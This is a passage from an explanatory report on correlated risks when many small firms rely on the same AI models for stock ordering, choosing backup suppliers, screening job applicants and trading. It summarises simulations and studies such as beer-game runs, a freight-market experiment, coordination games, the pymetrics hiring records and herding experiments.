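When demand only fluctuates around a fixed level, the right α is 0, because a surprise doesn't help predict future demand. In the experiment's unstable setting, where most changes last, the right α is 0.94. People averaged 0.59 in the stable setting and 0.89 in the unstable one. All the models also reacted to surprises in the stable setting, though less than people did, and all of them reacted too little in the unstable setting, where GPT-4's α was 0.33 and DeepSeek's was 0.26. If demand for a product permanently rose by 20 units, a forecaster with the right α would add about 19 units to the next forecast, people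 would add about 18, and GPT-4 would add fewer than 7. If demand rose permanently across a whole trade, shops that relied on models like these would all order too little for several rounds.

Models may do better when they work with standard stock formulas. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) ran 1,320 stock problems and found that combining Gemini 3 Flash with a conventional formula beat using either alone. The model scored 0.494 by itself, 0.538 when it received the formula's result and made the final decision, and 0.501 when it estimated demand and the formula set the order. Letting the formula set the order would correct a misapplied newsvendor rule, but it would pass a shared forecasting error into the order. In *AutoVend* (2026), five AI agents each ran 20 vending-machine sites for 180 simulated days, and four of them did worse than a simple rule-based stock policy.

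### The beer game

A newsvendor orders once for one shop, while the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, models orders passing along a supply chain. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next one up, and pays for unsold stock and for orders it can't yet fill. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments take about two weeks to arrive. Players often forget what they have already ordered and order it again, which makes the orders reaching the factory swing wildly.

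Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with language models and compared the results with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Older models did far worse than the students. Newer ones that reason before answering did better than them, with costs 33% lower for GPT-5 mini and 77% lower for Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. But outcomes varied enormously across 30 runs with the same customer demand, instructions and model.

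| Model | Average cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The retailer's orders varied slightly, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The variation also grew from week to week, because an unusual order in week 3 changes the stock and backlog figures that the model is given in week 6.

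Whether this instability matters for a whole economy depends on how much of it the chains share. Long and colleagues split the variance of an order into two parts. One part, V_D, comes from changes in customer demand, after averaging over the model's own randomness. The other, V_ε, is the variation between runs when demand is the same. Now suppose N separate chains use the same model and face the same demand. The variance of their average order is

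V_D + V_ε/N.

Random variation in orders averages out as more supply chains are added. It could ruin a single manufacturer in one chain but would have little effect on a national industry. Variation caused by the model's response to demand does not average out, because every chain responds alike.

The models' errors in the beer game also run in a consistent direction. Long and colleagues took 10 and then 100 answers for each decision and used the most common one. The orders did not become steadier, which suggests that random wording and unlucky draws were not the only problem. They blame the lack of any stable ordering policy, along with errors that recur in the samples, such as overreacting to a backlog and ignoring goods already on the way. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* likewise concludes from earlier studies that models, like people, fail to count everything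 in transit.

If a café's paper cups are two weeks late, an assistant that overlooks the outstanding order will recommend buying them again. If a port closure has delayed deliveries to every café in the region, the supplier will receive a wave of duplicate orders, then almost none once both shipments arrive. A spending limit would help. When Long and colleagues capped each agent's orders at a fixed budget, total costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Most small firms are already limited in this way by their bank balance.

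Telling every agent what customers were buying that week also cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. The same information would answer the wholesaler's question in the candle example, since the shops' tills would show sales of 100,000 in each of the three months.

Small shops' use of AI probably adds little to such swings at present, because sourcing is one of the functions in which firms use AI least. A corner shop is also a retailer, the position in the supply chain where the models' orders were steadiest. Its wholesaler is usually a larger firm whose planning staff or software may catch a strange order before it reaches the factory.

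### Backup suppliers and the first day

Shared advice on stock does harm when it is wrong, but shared advice on backup suppliers can do harm even when it is right, because too many firms may turn to the same supplier, as in the earlier example of the bakeries and the mill. In the simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, AI agents quickly crowded onto the same choice.

Takahiro Ezaki, Naoto Imura and Katsuhiro Nishinari ran a 30-day simulation in which 50 AI shippers each had one load a day to send with one of 20 carriers. Each shipper ranked three carriers, and the load went to the first with room left. If all three were full, the load was not shipped and the shipper paid a penalty. The carriers' total capacity was 30% above expected demand, so there was usually enough room somewhere. Ten shippers put cost first, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten expertise on the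 route, and the other ten weighed everything evenly.

On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the set of carriers drawn. The three most popular together received 62% to 96%. Given the same set, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the same carrier most often. In one set it was the cheapest carrier with a good record, a sensible choice for almost anyone. But a carrier could haul only 27 to 70 tons a day and the average load was 16 tons, so even the largest could take only four or five of the loads.

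The crowding then eased. In the market that the researchers followed most closely, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Two of the market's rules could have caused this, and the researchers separated them by slowing down one of them:

- *Capacity limits.* A full carrier turned loads away, which sent shippers to their second and third choices and gave new carriers without any customer ratings their first work.
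- *Congestion prices.* A carrier that turned work away raised its price the next day, by 10% of the gap between the demand it faced and its capacity. When the researchers cut that rate to 5% and then 2%, the favourite lost customers more slowly but ended the month with a similar share, between 15% and 17%.

Capacity limits therefore caused most of the spread of shippers across carriers, and prices determined how fast it happened. Shippers bore the cost of this adjustment, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per ton and unit of distance and their gains from trade halved. After a month, the top three carriers still received 42% of recent first choices, compared with 18% when shippers chose at random.

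The researchers then changed what the shippers could see. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity for the day cut the top three carriers' final share from 46% to 29% and doubled the shippers' gains, mainly because far fewer loads went unserved. Shuffling the list of carriers or displaying their popularity had no clear effect. Dividing the shippers among the three vendors' models also had no clear effect, as expected given that the models favoured the same carrier. With GPT, concentration stayed low when each shipper saw a random selection of up to ten carriers, but rose sharply at fifteen. With Claude, it stayed low at every list length after the first weeks.

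Only the first day's crowding matters to a bakery that needs flour in an emergency, and the mills may not publish how much they can still supply. But the simulation probably overstates the crowding, because all 50 shippers used the same instructions and the same facts about each carrier. The researchers describe the first-day result as an upper bound. Real bakeries differ in location, the flour they use and the millers they know personally, and an owner who mentions these things will get a more specific answer.

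### Asking for a different answer

The freight shippers did not know that others were choosing at the same time. In two versions of the naming experiment described earlier, Ballestero and colleagues told participants that a partner was choosing too. One version rewarded them for giving the same answer as the partner, and the other for giving a different one. A third version offered neither reward and asked only for a valid answer. Each of the 301 people took part in one version and could win a dollar. The researchers also asked each of the 16 models every question 50 times per version, which produced 28,800 replies. They calculated the agreement rate, the chance that two randomly chosen replies to the same question match.

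| Who is choosing | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

When rewarded for differing, copies agreed less than half as often as when any answer would do, but they started from such a high level that they still collided far more than people. According to the theory behind the game, copies have trouble because two players with nothing to tell them apart can differ reliably only by choosing at random. A player who picks evenly among n options avoids matching any opponent with probability (n − 1)/n.

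Models varied widely in how well they differed from their copies. DeepSeek-R1's copies agreed 11% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12%, while those of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, agreed 93% of the time, about as often as when they were trying to match. Ballestero and colleagues also looked for ways to bring the figure down:

- *Mixed models.* Pairing different models cut agreement from 27% to 8%, still twice the human rate. Models that agreed more when any answer would do also agreed more when they had to differ.
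- *Personas.* The researchers told the models to answer as particular people, using the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants. This moved copies closer to human behaviour but left them well behind people at differing. Between different models, personas brought no improvement at all.
- *Higher temperature.* At the highest setting that each model allowed, agreement fell in all three versions. People were still better at differing, and the models became worse at matching.
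- *Information about the partner.* Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself lowered agreement by about two percentage points. Telling it that it faced a person raised it by about one.
- *Random choice from a list.* The researchers asked each model to write down 100 valid answers, or as many as exist, and then to pick one at random. Copies agreed 12% of the time and different models 3%.

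The last result is the most useful for contingency plans because it shows that the models could produce many other answers. When copies of a model simply pick an obscure answer, they tend to pick the same one.

If 300 bakeries each choose a backup mill, each bakery can expect the number of others choosing the same mill to be 299 times the agreement rate. The rates in the experiment can illustrate this, assuming that they carry over and that there are many mills.

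| How the bakeries choose | Agreement rate | Others at the same mill |
|---|---|---|
| All use one model and just ask for a good mill | 58% | 173 |
| All use one model and ask for a mill others won't pick | 27% | 81 |
| The same request, split evenly among three models | 8% or 27%, depending on the pair | 43 |
| All use one model and ask it to pick at random from a long list | 12% | 36 |
| Owners choose for themselves, trying to differ | 4% | 12 |

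If a mill can take 50 new customers, only the last three arrangements would work. The first row is the most realistic for owners who ask today. A real list of mills would include some that are plainly better than others, unlike the cities and colours in the experiment. Mixing vendors helped in this experiment but had no clear effect in the freight market, probably because the freight market often had a best carrier that every vendor's model could identify. Choosing at random would spread bakeries across mills even when one mill is clearly best, but some bakeries would end up with a worse mill than they could have had.

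### When the model itself is unavailable

A contingency plan usually covers what happens if a supplier fails. If a firm relies on an AI assistant for ordering or planning, the assistant's vendor is also a supplier, and it may supply the firm's neighbours, competitors and wholesaler too.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Every customer who used the models lost their advice on the same day, whether or not that advice was sound. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Using models from two American companies therefore protects a firm less against this kind of interruption than against a technical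 fault at one of them.

The effect on small firms was probably modest, as customers could turn to less advanced models or to another vendor. But the case shows how a shared supplier can make many firms lose service at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 shops loses its planning tool for 19 days a year, the length of the withdrawal. If the interruptions come at unrelated times, about 52 shops lack the tool on any given day, and a wholesaler can help them by phone. If all the shops depend on the same model, all 1,000 lose the tool on the same 19 days. Each shop has the same downtime in both cases, so its owner has no more reason to prepare for the second than for the first.

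A shop that buys its stock software and its customer-service assistant from different vendors could lose both at once if both vendors build on the same foundation model. An order against OpenAI, which has most of the paying consumers in Egan and colleagues' card data, would affect many more people than the one against Anthropic did. Short outages also happen, and researchers have used ChatGPT's to measure how heavily investors depend on it.

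The assistant could also fail when owners most need it. After a storm or port closure, a thousand owners may need new suppliers, and many of them will turn to the same assistant on the same morning, when the vendor's service may already be under strain. During an outage, an owner who keeps the list of backup suppliers only in the assistant's chat history would lose access to both the list and the assistant. If the vendor stays offline for weeks, most of its customers will probably move to one or two well-known rivals, and shops that used to get their forecasts from different companies may end up using the same one.

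## Screening job applicants with shared models

Employers who share a model can all pursue the same applicant, but those who miss out can hire someone else. Large employers already rely on a few vendors for screening. More than 60% of America's hundred largest companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, in May 2023, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). A small employer who pastes résumés into a popular chatbot becomes similarly dependent on a shared model without buying anything.

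### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each applicant has a true value, the same for both firms, that neither firm can see. A firm can rank the applicants itself, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

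Suppose three applicants are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. In the firms' own rankings, each wrong pair halves the likelihood, so the best applicant comes first 57% of the time. The algorithm ranks the best applicant first 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

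| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.9 | 61.9 |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whether or not its rival does. But when both switch, each gets 61.9, less than the 62.1 each got when both used their own rankings.

The loss comes from the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on a list that the first has already used, whereas with its own ranking it could hire a strong applicant whom the first overlooked. In the example, the best applicant ends up without a job 11.6% of the time when the rankings are separate and 12.6% when they are shared. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which can either take the second name on its list or meet again the next day and rank the remaining applicants afresh.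 Under their conditions, the second meeting produces the better hire.

They prove that in the Mallows model, however good the firms' own rankings are, some algorithm creates this trap. But the range of such algorithms can be narrow, and in the example it includes only those that put the best applicant first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own ranking, and above it both firms gain by sharing. In another model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. In a third, with 15 applicants, the second firm does better with its rival's algorithm than with an equally accurate ranking of its own.

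The losses in these examples are also small. In the table's example, the total value of the two hires falls by 0.3%. Kleinberg and Raghavan find a loss of about 4% in one case with three applicants. In another of their cases, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

### Reading the same document

Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which two firms have equally good information and only how much of it they share varies. Half of the applicants are highly productive. Each firm has enough jobs for a quarter of the applicants, and everyone applies to both. Each firm's AI agent reads either the CVs or the cover letters. Either document yields a score of 1 for a highly productive applicant and 0 for anyone else, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

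If both agents read the CVs, each applicant has the same score at both firms, and the firms fill their jobs by hiring everyone who scores above 0.5. A productive applicant scores above that cutoff 69% of the time. Half of the applicants are productive and half get jobs, so the share of hires who are productive is also 69%.

If one agent reads the CVs and the other the letters, each applicant has two separate chances. Too many applicants would pass the old cutoff, so the firms can raise it to about 1.05. A productive applicant clears the new cutoff at any one firm 48% of the time, and at one firm or both 73% of the time. As a result, 73% of the hires would be productive. If the firms hire 500 of 1,000 applicants, that is about 364 productive hires instead of 346.

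A single shared algorithm could do even better if it read both documents. Averaging the two scores reduces the error enough that 76% of the hires are productive, so the loss in the example comes from ignoring the letters. Hedden and Raghavan make this argument for pooling information.

Real employers' judgements are never fully independent, but people's judgements seem to overlap less than models' do. Ballestero and colleagues cite Houser and colleagues (2026), who found that language models rated CVs more alike than human resources professionals did. In the résumé ratings described earlier, the errors of different vendors' models were also strongly correlated, so two employers who choose different models would probably get only part of the benefit of reading different documents.

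### Markets with many employers

The benefit of separate judgements grows with the number of employers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows this for a market in which applicants also choose between firms. The same happens in the CV example when more firms share the same total number of jobs and each has its own independent source of information.

| Independent evaluations of each applicant | Share of hires who are productive |
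|---|---|
| 1 (all firms share it) | 69% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 100 | 88% |

When firms evaluate applicants separately, an applicant gets a job if the best of their scores is above the cutoff. A weak applicant may get one lucky score, but when there are many evaluations, a strong applicant's best score is nearly always higher. Peng and Garg prove that with enough firms, almost everyone hired comes from the top of the pool, even if each firm's judgement is poor. This result requires very large errors to be rare, as they are under a bell curve. Hedden and Raghavan mention a later result by Peng and Garg that when extreme errors are common, an applicant's best score comes to depend on luck alone as the number of firms grows, and everyone has the same chance of a job.

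Peng and Garg also find that successful applicants do better under a shared algorithm because they can choose among several offers, as in the résumé-screening simulation described earlier. In the CV example, every successful applicant gets their preferred firm when both agents read the same document, but only about 63% do when the agents read different documents. Fairly strong applicants lose out when the shared algorithm happens to underrate them, because some firm would almost certainly have hired them if evaluations were separate.

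In that simulation, applying widely helped less when employers shared a model. In Peng and Garg's market, it does not help at all when they share one, which hurts underrated applicants but benefits those who cannot afford many applications. Peng and Garg give the example of American college admissions, where an application can cost up to $100 and students who sent 15 or more were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. When firms judge separately and some people apply much more widely than others, a weak applicant who applies to many firms can beat a stronger one who applies to only two, and the average quality of hires falls.

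### A limit on the loss

Under fairly general conditions, there is a limit to how much employers can lose by sharing a source of advice. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, of the original model), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extend the two-firm model to any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. They prove that when every firm uses the ranking that suits it best, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best possible allocation of rankings would produce.

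The proof compares the actual outcome with that best allocation. If applicants who account for at least half of the value in the best allocation take jobs before the firms that would have hired them choose, the actual outcome includes at least half of the value. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when those firms choose. Each of them could expect to get its share of that value by switching to the ranking it would have used in the best allocation. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must together already be earning more than half of the value.

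Half is a weak guarantee, and Kleinberg and colleagues construct a market that comes close to it. One applicant is outstanding, another is nearly as good and a huge number are worthless. One shared ranking always puts the outstanding applicant first but is useless for comparing the others. Every firm uses it in the hope of choosing first, so the second-best applicant almost never gets a job. Ordinary markets have many more good applicants, and the losses in the earlier examples were far smaller. The researchers conclude that monoculture in this kind of market seems "to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

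The guarantee requires that a ranking is at least as likely to put any two applicants in the right order as in the wrong one. If the right order can be as little as 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the best allocation can be worth up to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times the actual outcome. The guaranteed share of the best allocation's value then falls from 50% to 39% at δ = 0.2 and to 20% at δ = 0.5. If the rankings can be biased without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

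Language models could break this condition if they prefer résumés written in their own style, as experiments suggest they do. A weaker applicant who had polished a résumé with the employer's model might then rank above a stronger one who wrote without help. If all employers used that model, the stronger applicant would be at the same disadvantage everywhere. If employers used several models, applicants could hardly match the style of all of them, and the bias would matter less. The advantage would also shrink if nearly everyone wrote with the same assistant, but employers would then learn less from résumés about how applicants differ.

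The guarantee also assumes that firms know which source serves them best. A shop owner who has never compared a chatbot's ranking with anyone else's may keep using the chatbot even if it ranks applicants poorly.

### Four million applications through one vendor

The largest body of evidence on real applicants comes from pymetrics, a company that screened people by how they played online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of 4.2 million applications, which 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored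 above 0.5, about 58% of applicants for the average position.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had rejected people independently at the average rate, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's actual rejection rate, and found more systemic rejection than chance predicts at every number of applications. The 4% represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

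Employers rarely used identical models. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one employer used, but very few people applied to two employers with the same one. Most of the overlap seems to come from the data. Applicants played pymetrics' games once, and the company reused their results for 330 days, so different clients' models used the same results. Someone who played badly because they were tired might have that result used in ten applications.

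To find out whether applying more widely would have helped, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample of past applicants on 495 models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got recommendations from at least 52 models. Because people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, the researchers then drew jobs at random from those that people with overlapping applications had applied for, about 145 per person. Applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had made independent decisions. A recommendation only put the applicant in the group that a recruiter might consider, so getting a job would take more applications.

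A rate of shared rejections above chance does not by itself show that a shared vendor caused them. Weak applicants fail more often than others even when every employer judges separately. In the CV example, each firm turns down 69% of applicants when the agents read different documents. If the firms' rejections were unrelated, 47% of applicants would be rejected by both. The actual figure is 50%, because weak applicants tend to fail at both firms. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of applicants' quality.

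One comparison is an experiment by Kline and colleagues (2022), which sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in the experiment closely matched the chance baseline. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants to fail repeatedly. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between people.

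A second finding does not depend on applicants' quality. American regulators look for possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's and the gap is statistically significant. With all of pymetrics's positions combined, every racial group passed this test. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, so the true number may be higher.

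The employers in this study differ greatly from small firms. More than half had annual revenue above $5 billion, and the average position attracted 2,404 applications. The models scored applicants' game results instead of résumés. A language model that reads ten résumés for a café has different information and probably makes different mistakes. But the café's applicants may send the same résumé to every employer in town, much as pymetrics reused each applicant's game results across employers.

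### Human and AI recruiters

Replacing people with a shared model matters most if people would have chosen differently from one another. Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) tested this with 277 freelance recruiters in Ecuador for *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank. For each of ten vacancies, a recruiter chose between two applicants who had similar education, experience and age but differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they were Venezuelan migrants. The researchers then gave the same pairs to teams of AI recruiters built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

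Each recruiter's score measured how closely their choices matched the AI's typical choice. The average human recruiter scored 1.77 standard deviations below an AI that had received only the task instructions. Telling the AI to act as a particular recruiter, with that person's background, cut the gap to 1.53. Also limiting the AI to the screens that the recruiter had looked at cut the gap to 0.80, so much of the difference seems to come from people using only part of the information.

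The average person was much closer to a recruiter who tossed a coin, only 0.30 standard deviations away. The mixture that best reproduced the people's scores was 89% coin tossing. The recruiters were not necessarily careless, because applicants matched so closely may have had no right order. But when recruiters choose differently, the jobs are spread among more applicants. Suppose two such applicants compete for the same ten vacancies. If every employer effectively tosses a coin, each applicant has about a 0.1% chance of losing all ten. If every employer follows one model that always makes the same choice, one applicant gets ten offers and the other gets none.

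Employers don't always follow the ranking, and the size of the pool seems to matter. Bommasani and colleagues treat an applicant without a recommendation as rejected, because nobody could read 2,404 applications for a position, but they did not observe the employers' decisions. For smaller pools, they cite Fabris and colleagues (2026), who found that people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. If ten employers each made such exceptions independently, an applicant whom the shared model always ranked in the bottom half would miss all ten shortlists 2% to 14% of the time. If they all followed the ranking strictly, that applicant would always miss all ten. Exceptions do not always improve decisions, and Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm led to better hires. They also cite one in which people with algorithmic advice discriminated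 more than people without it.

### Whether a shared model excludes more people

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that employers' use of the same algorithm shuts more people out of work, since the number of jobs is the same whichever algorithms employers use. An applicant rejected by one firm may also still be hired by the next. If the first firm hires the top-ranked applicant, the second-ranked applicant is at the top of the shared list when the second firm hires.

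The pymetrics records cannot test the argument about the number of jobs, because they contain recommendations, not hires. They do show why screening can differ from hiring. In Peng and Garg's market, firms that share a ranking lower their cutoff until all the jobs are filled. A cutoff fixed at 0.5 stays there even if the same people fail at every firm. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed cutoff leaves more people out under monoculture, but say that for hiring, a fixed cutoff amounts to assuming fewer jobs.

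They also think that passing a screening is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, and compare that applicant to a sports team that had a chance when the season began but missed the playoffs. They concede that interviews give practice and confidence. Repeated early rejection could also do more harm than they suppose, since Bommasani and colleagues cite research that links long unemployment to worse health and finds that it makes later interviews less likely.

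The point about runners-up has some support, as 96% of people who applied to ten positions got at least one recommendation. But pymetrics trained different models for different clients, and that variety may explain the result. If every client had used the same model and a fixed cutoff, an applicant who scored below the cutoff once would have scored below it every time.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing an algorithm could reduce or worsen discrimination. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, using one everywhere guarantees that a group is shut out, while a mixture may leave each group some openings. If no algorithm is that biased, a single one can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by accident. They add that bias is easier to find when one ranking determines the results. The pymetrics study partly supports this. Bommasani and colleagues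 could follow applicants across employers because a single vendor held all the records, but that vendor's own pooled analysis had missed the problem that appeared in individual positions.

Hedden and Raghavan take another objection more seriously. If the first few recruiters skip a good applicant's profile, a hiring platform may show it to fewer people and so never get the data to correct its mistake. With separate systems, an unlucky start in one doesn't affect the others. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, in which every firm learned how each hire had performed. Firms made better hires when they started with separate information than when they shared information of the same quality, and better hires still when they pooled all their initial information. Small employers who use the same chatbot have neither advantage, because they see the same ranking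 and nobody collects the results of their hires.

### Hiring one person a year

A florist who hires one assistant a year can't tell whether a shared model has made her choices worse. In the CV example, the chance that a hire is productive falls from 73% to 69% when the firms read the same document, so she would make one extra bad hire about every 26 years. Together, 1,000 such firms would make about 38 extra bad hires a year.

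With twenty applications instead of 2,404, an owner can read them all and interview several people. The interviews make a shared ranking less important because they add information the model does not have. But if the owner interviews only the model's top three, they can't help anyone the model ranked lower. If every owner in town does this with the same model, an underrated applicant could get no interviews, even though each owner makes the final choice in person.

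A shared ranking can delay hiring, which affects small firms more than it affects the average quality of hires. Suppose ten cafés want a waiter for the summer, and the same thirty people apply to all of them. If the cafés share a ranking, they all make their first offer to the same person, who accepts one. The other nine then make offers to the second person, and so on. If each round takes three days, the last café fills its job after a month. If the cafés rank applicants independently, their first offers go to eight or nine different people, and nearly all the cafés have a waiter within a week. Hedden and Raghavan mention this congestion as a caveat to their argument. A large employer that hires fifty people at a time can make fifty offers at once, so a few refusals delay it little.

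Small firms often hire at different times, which removes much of this congestion. A café that hires in March and another that hires in June draw on different applicants, and the person who ranked second in March may rank first in June. The risk for applicants is greater in a small town or a narrow trade, where there may not be 25 employers to apply to. If most local owners use the same model, an applicant it rates poorly has few other places to try.

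## Evidence from financial markets

Much of the evidence on prices, inventory and hiring comes from simulations, partly because nobody keeps a common record of what small business owners decide and when. Stock exchanges, however, time every trade to the millisecond, and researchers can often work out which trades came from individual investors, so they can check whether people trade more alike when they have access to the same adviser. Economists have studied herding in markets for decades, and their models help distinguish investors copying each other from investors following the same advice.

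### Copying others and sharing an adviser

In 1992, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how sensible people who learn from one another can all make the same mistake. Suppose shop owners decide one after another whether to stock a new toy that is equally likely to sell well or badly. Stocking it pays only if it is more likely than not to sell well. Each owner has a private hint, perhaps from a few regular customers, that is right 70% of the time. Owners can see what earlier owners chose but not the hints behind those choices.

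The first owner follows her hint and stocks the toy, and the second does the same. The third can infer that both had good hints. Even if her own hint is bad, the toy still has a 70% chance of selling well given two good hints and one bad one, so she stocks it. Later owners therefore can't learn anything about her hint from her choice, and the fourth owner and everyone after her face the same decision she did. Economists call this an information cascade. With hints of this quality, about 16% of cascades settle on the wrong choice.

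Now suppose that the owners never see each other's choices but all ask the same adviser. The table compares the arrangements for 1,000 owners.

| How the owners decide | Owners who choose wrongly, on average | Chance that most owners choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows a private hint | 30% | practically zero |
| Each watches the earlier owners | 16% | 16% |
| All follow one adviser who is right 80% of the time | 20% | 20% |
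| All follow one adviser who is right 90% of the time | 10% | 10% |

Any single owner makes better decisions by following either adviser than by following her own hint. But with the adviser who is right 80% of the time, the majority of owners is wrong more often than in a cascade, even though no owner copies another.

A cascade also rests on very little information, so it breaks easily. If a trade magazine published one hint that the toy would sell badly, as reliable as the owners' own hints, the next owner whose own hint was also bad would have no reason to follow the crowd. Owners who share an adviser get no such warning. An owner who asks the model and then sees the toy in three neighbouring shops may take this as independent confirmation, even though all three asked the same model.

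### Language models in a herding experiment

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) reran an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, to test whether language models herd as people do. In the original experiment, 32 professionals from London financial institutions worked in groups of eight, trading an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. In every round, each trader saw the earlier trades and received a private signal of good or bad news, which was right 70% of the time. The researchers picked one trader at random to trade, and a pricing rule then adjusted the price.

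Hansen and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, gave the same task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. They ran two versions of the experiment:

- *Certain news.* Everybody knows that news has changed the asset's value, so the price rises after each purchase by as much as the purchase reveals. Two purchases take it from 50 to 84. A trader with a bad signal then values the asset at 70 and should sell. The same two choices that would lock shop owners into a cascade have no such effect here, because the price already includes what they revealed.
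- *Uncertain news.* There is only a 15% chance that any news has occurred, so the pricing rule treats most trades as noise and moves the price slowly. Traders with a signal know that there is news. After a run of purchases the price is still too low, and it can pay to buy whatever the signal says.

| Decision | Certain news, people | Certain news, models | Uncertain news, people | Uncertain news, models |
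|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the private signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow it one way, otherwise don't trade | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Trade with the majority whatever the signal | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trade against the majority whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Don't trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

The professionals' figures for trading with and against the majority are Hansen and Lee's estimates, and the table leaves out rarer decisions.

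The models did not herd, but this was partly a weakness. When news was uncertain, herding would have been more profitable in 37% of their decisions. In one round, traders had already bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, which is what the signal alone implies. Counting the earlier trades gives 96 and 83, so buying was right with either signal. The same neglect of earlier trades explains the 9% of decisions against the majority in the first version, because a model that considered only its own signal would sell even on good news once the price had passed 70.

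Telling the models to act like professional traders who maximise profit hardly changed the results. Hansen and Lee then told the models whenever herding would be profitable. With uncertain news, the models now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. In longer simulated markets, traders who behaved this way usually brought the price to its true value fastest, but their average error never disappeared because a few markets settled on the wrong value after early signals misled everyone. A bank might well tune its trading software this way, but a business owner asking a general chatbot would get something closer to the untuned behaviour.

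Hansen and Lee also replaced the white and blue signals with green and red. Little changed when green meant good news. When red meant good news and green meant bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51% with uncertain news, and a quarter of all decisions were backwards. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, while the newer Claude 3.7 was hardly affected. Every trader who relied on Claude 3.5 would have sold on good news, which is a shared error without herding. Colour labels may be a minor problem for current models, but an inventory report that marks the fastest-selling products in red could conceivably cause similar errors.

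The experiment could not detect the effect of shared advice, because the researchers gave every trader a separate signal. Investors who ask a chatbot about a company get their signal from the chatbot. If one model supplied the same signal to all eight traders, they would all be wrong together in 30% of cases, and a test for herding would still detect no herding. Hansen and Lee raise the possibility that if people use AI to interpret news, their signals will become more alike and markets more correlated.

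Models that ignore other people's trades may still follow their opinions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes tests in which models copied analysts' ratings included in their prompts. Similarly, a shop owner who pastes a supplier's optimistic sales forecast into a chat may get the supplier's view back as advice.

### Models that receive the same news

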